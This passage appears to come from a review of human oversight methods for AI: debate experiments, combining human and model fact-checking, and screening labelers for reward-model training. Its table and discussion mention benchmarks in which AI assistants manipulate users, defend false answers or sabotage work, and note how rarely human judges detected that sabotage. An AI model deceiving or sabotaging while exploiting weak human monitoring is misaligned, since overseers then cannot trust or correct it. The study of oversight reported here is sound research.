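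The judges' ability seems to have mattered too. The two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time. Two people with a true accuracy of 84 percent would get 36 out of 36 about once in 530 attempts. Picking the best two afterwards makes such a run more likely, but probably not by enough for luck alone to explain it.

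*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a larger benefit with models as debaters. According to a survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 60 percent of the time without the text or a debate, and 88 percent with a debate. When other models acted as judges, selecting more persuasive arguments improved accuracy in debates but reduced it when there was only one adviser. More capable judges were better at recognizing the correct side, however skilled the debaters were.

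### How hiding a text differs from lacking expertise

Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters information the judge lacks, just as an expert knows things a labeler doesn't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) interpret the earlier studies in *Human-AI Complementarity* as showing that debate helps only when such a gap exists. This could explain why judges who had 90 seconds to search the story gained nothing from debate, although those experiments also had fewer rounds.

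A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand passages quoted from it. If the question is why a character left a party, a debater can quote the sentence that explains it, and any competent reader will see that it answers the question. The story is also short and complete, and nobody disputes what it says.

Someone without medical training may see the decisive evidence and still not know how to interpret it. Suppose one debater quotes a study reporting more bleeding in patients who took warfarin with ibuprofen, and the other quotes a leaflet recommending ibuprofen for headaches. Both quotations could be genuine. To choose between them, the judge has to recognize that the leaflet is about healthy adults, and perhaps also decide whether the study is reliable. The ability to weigh such evidence is part of expertise, and a debater can't give it to the judge by quoting sources.

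*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests this more directly, using debates about real-world claims. Researchers recruited people on Prolific with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Judges were more accurate after a debate between models than after hearing from one model. A single model was also about twice as likely as a debate to make judges with mainstream views more confident in a wrong answer they held from start to finish (20.0 percent against 9.9 percent). The researchers chose participants for their beliefs, not their skill, and many will have already known something about COVID-19.

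Debate is also usually compared with a single adviser who is right only half the time, which favors debate because a judge who always agrees with that adviser does no better than chance. Real models are right much more often, so a judge who always agrees with them is harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a method such as debate did better than judges who simply consulted a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

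### Combining people's judgments with a model's

Another approach is to use the model's judgment for most cases and send people only those where its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They recruited people through Prolific from a pool "filtered for general competency but not specifically for fact-verification ability," and 475 of them checked sentences using a search engine. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the most common answer for each sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. A model that also searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time.

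The model was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 60.5 percent right, while people got 71.3 percent. Using people's answers for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, or to 91.3 percent when people also saw evidence the model had found but not its verdict. When people saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. As they gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

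The answer key came from other human raters, whom Jain and colleagues describe as high quality, so these figures partly measure agreement with better raters. Still, individual judges who met a general standard and could look things up gave the wrong verdict about a quarter of the time. The effect of practice also gives developers a reason to keep testing labelers after hiring them, since an entry score may soon be out of date.

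*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) tried a similar method on a wider range of problems, with data collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The 420 participants came from a pool of fact checkers whom Prolific had already qualified and who had experience evaluating models. They probably resemble screened labelers more closely than most participants in these studies do. Participants could use the web and AI tools but could not rely on AI alone. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

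| Task | Individuals | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an assistant that manipulates a user (Hidden Agenda) | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Spotting an assistant that defends false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Finding facts on the web (FACTS Search) | 58.5% | 86.7% |
| Hard questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 51.5% | 80.6% |
| Spotting sabotage in a model's work (SHADE-Arena) | 43.8% | 57.8% |
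| Expert-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3% | 68.2% |
| Varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 24.0% | 61.6% |
| Expert-level questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| All of these | 43.5% | 68.9% |

Accuracy varied widely among participants from the same pool, even between tasks with the same form. When asked whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, they answered yes or no correctly 78 percent of the time on Hidden Agenda and 44 percent on SHADE-Arena. About two-thirds of the SHADE-Arena examples involved sabotage, so someone who always answered yes would have beaten both the participants and the model. On GPQA, the correct answer was always the first option, so the participants' and the model's scores may both be unreliable measures of ability.

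Combining people's answers with the model's raised the model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of items. The model's confidence predicted those items poorly overall and not at all on the deception tasks.

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right. In the second method, the model split each question into smaller questions,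 and people answered the ones where its confidence was low. This helped with searching and reading but failed completely on deception, where the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

These modest results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

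### What this means for labelers without help

Most developers assumed in their screening tests that labelers would judge outputs without help from another model. The experiments suggest that selecting people for diligence or a good work record does not make them accurate on hard questions without such help. Recchia and colleagues' Prolific participants answered 55 percent of two-option questions correctly using only their own knowledge. A team of labelers with that accuracy would give a reward model very little information about which answer is correct.

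Time and access to sources may make a large difference. The ten freelancers who searched the web for about 20 minutes averaged 73 percent on similar subjects. The people and questions were different, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide to how much research helps. But a developer tests candidates under the wrong conditions if screening gives them no time to look things up and the job does, or the reverse.

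A labeler without help also differs from the participants who answered alone, because the labeler has read the model's outputs. The participants' score may therefore overestimate a labeler's accuracy when the outputs mislead and underestimate it when they explain a correct answer clearly.

The best reason to think that a harder screening test could work is that some people scored far higher than others who had met the same entry standard. They include the two people whom Bowman and colleagues removed and the two most accurate freelancers. Those freelancers were the best of ten, so luck probably raised their scores. Still, a 48-question test with a passing score of 39 would admit someone with a true accuracy of 88 percent about 94 percent of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 73 percent about 13 percent of the time. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, testing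 each candidate would cost $840.
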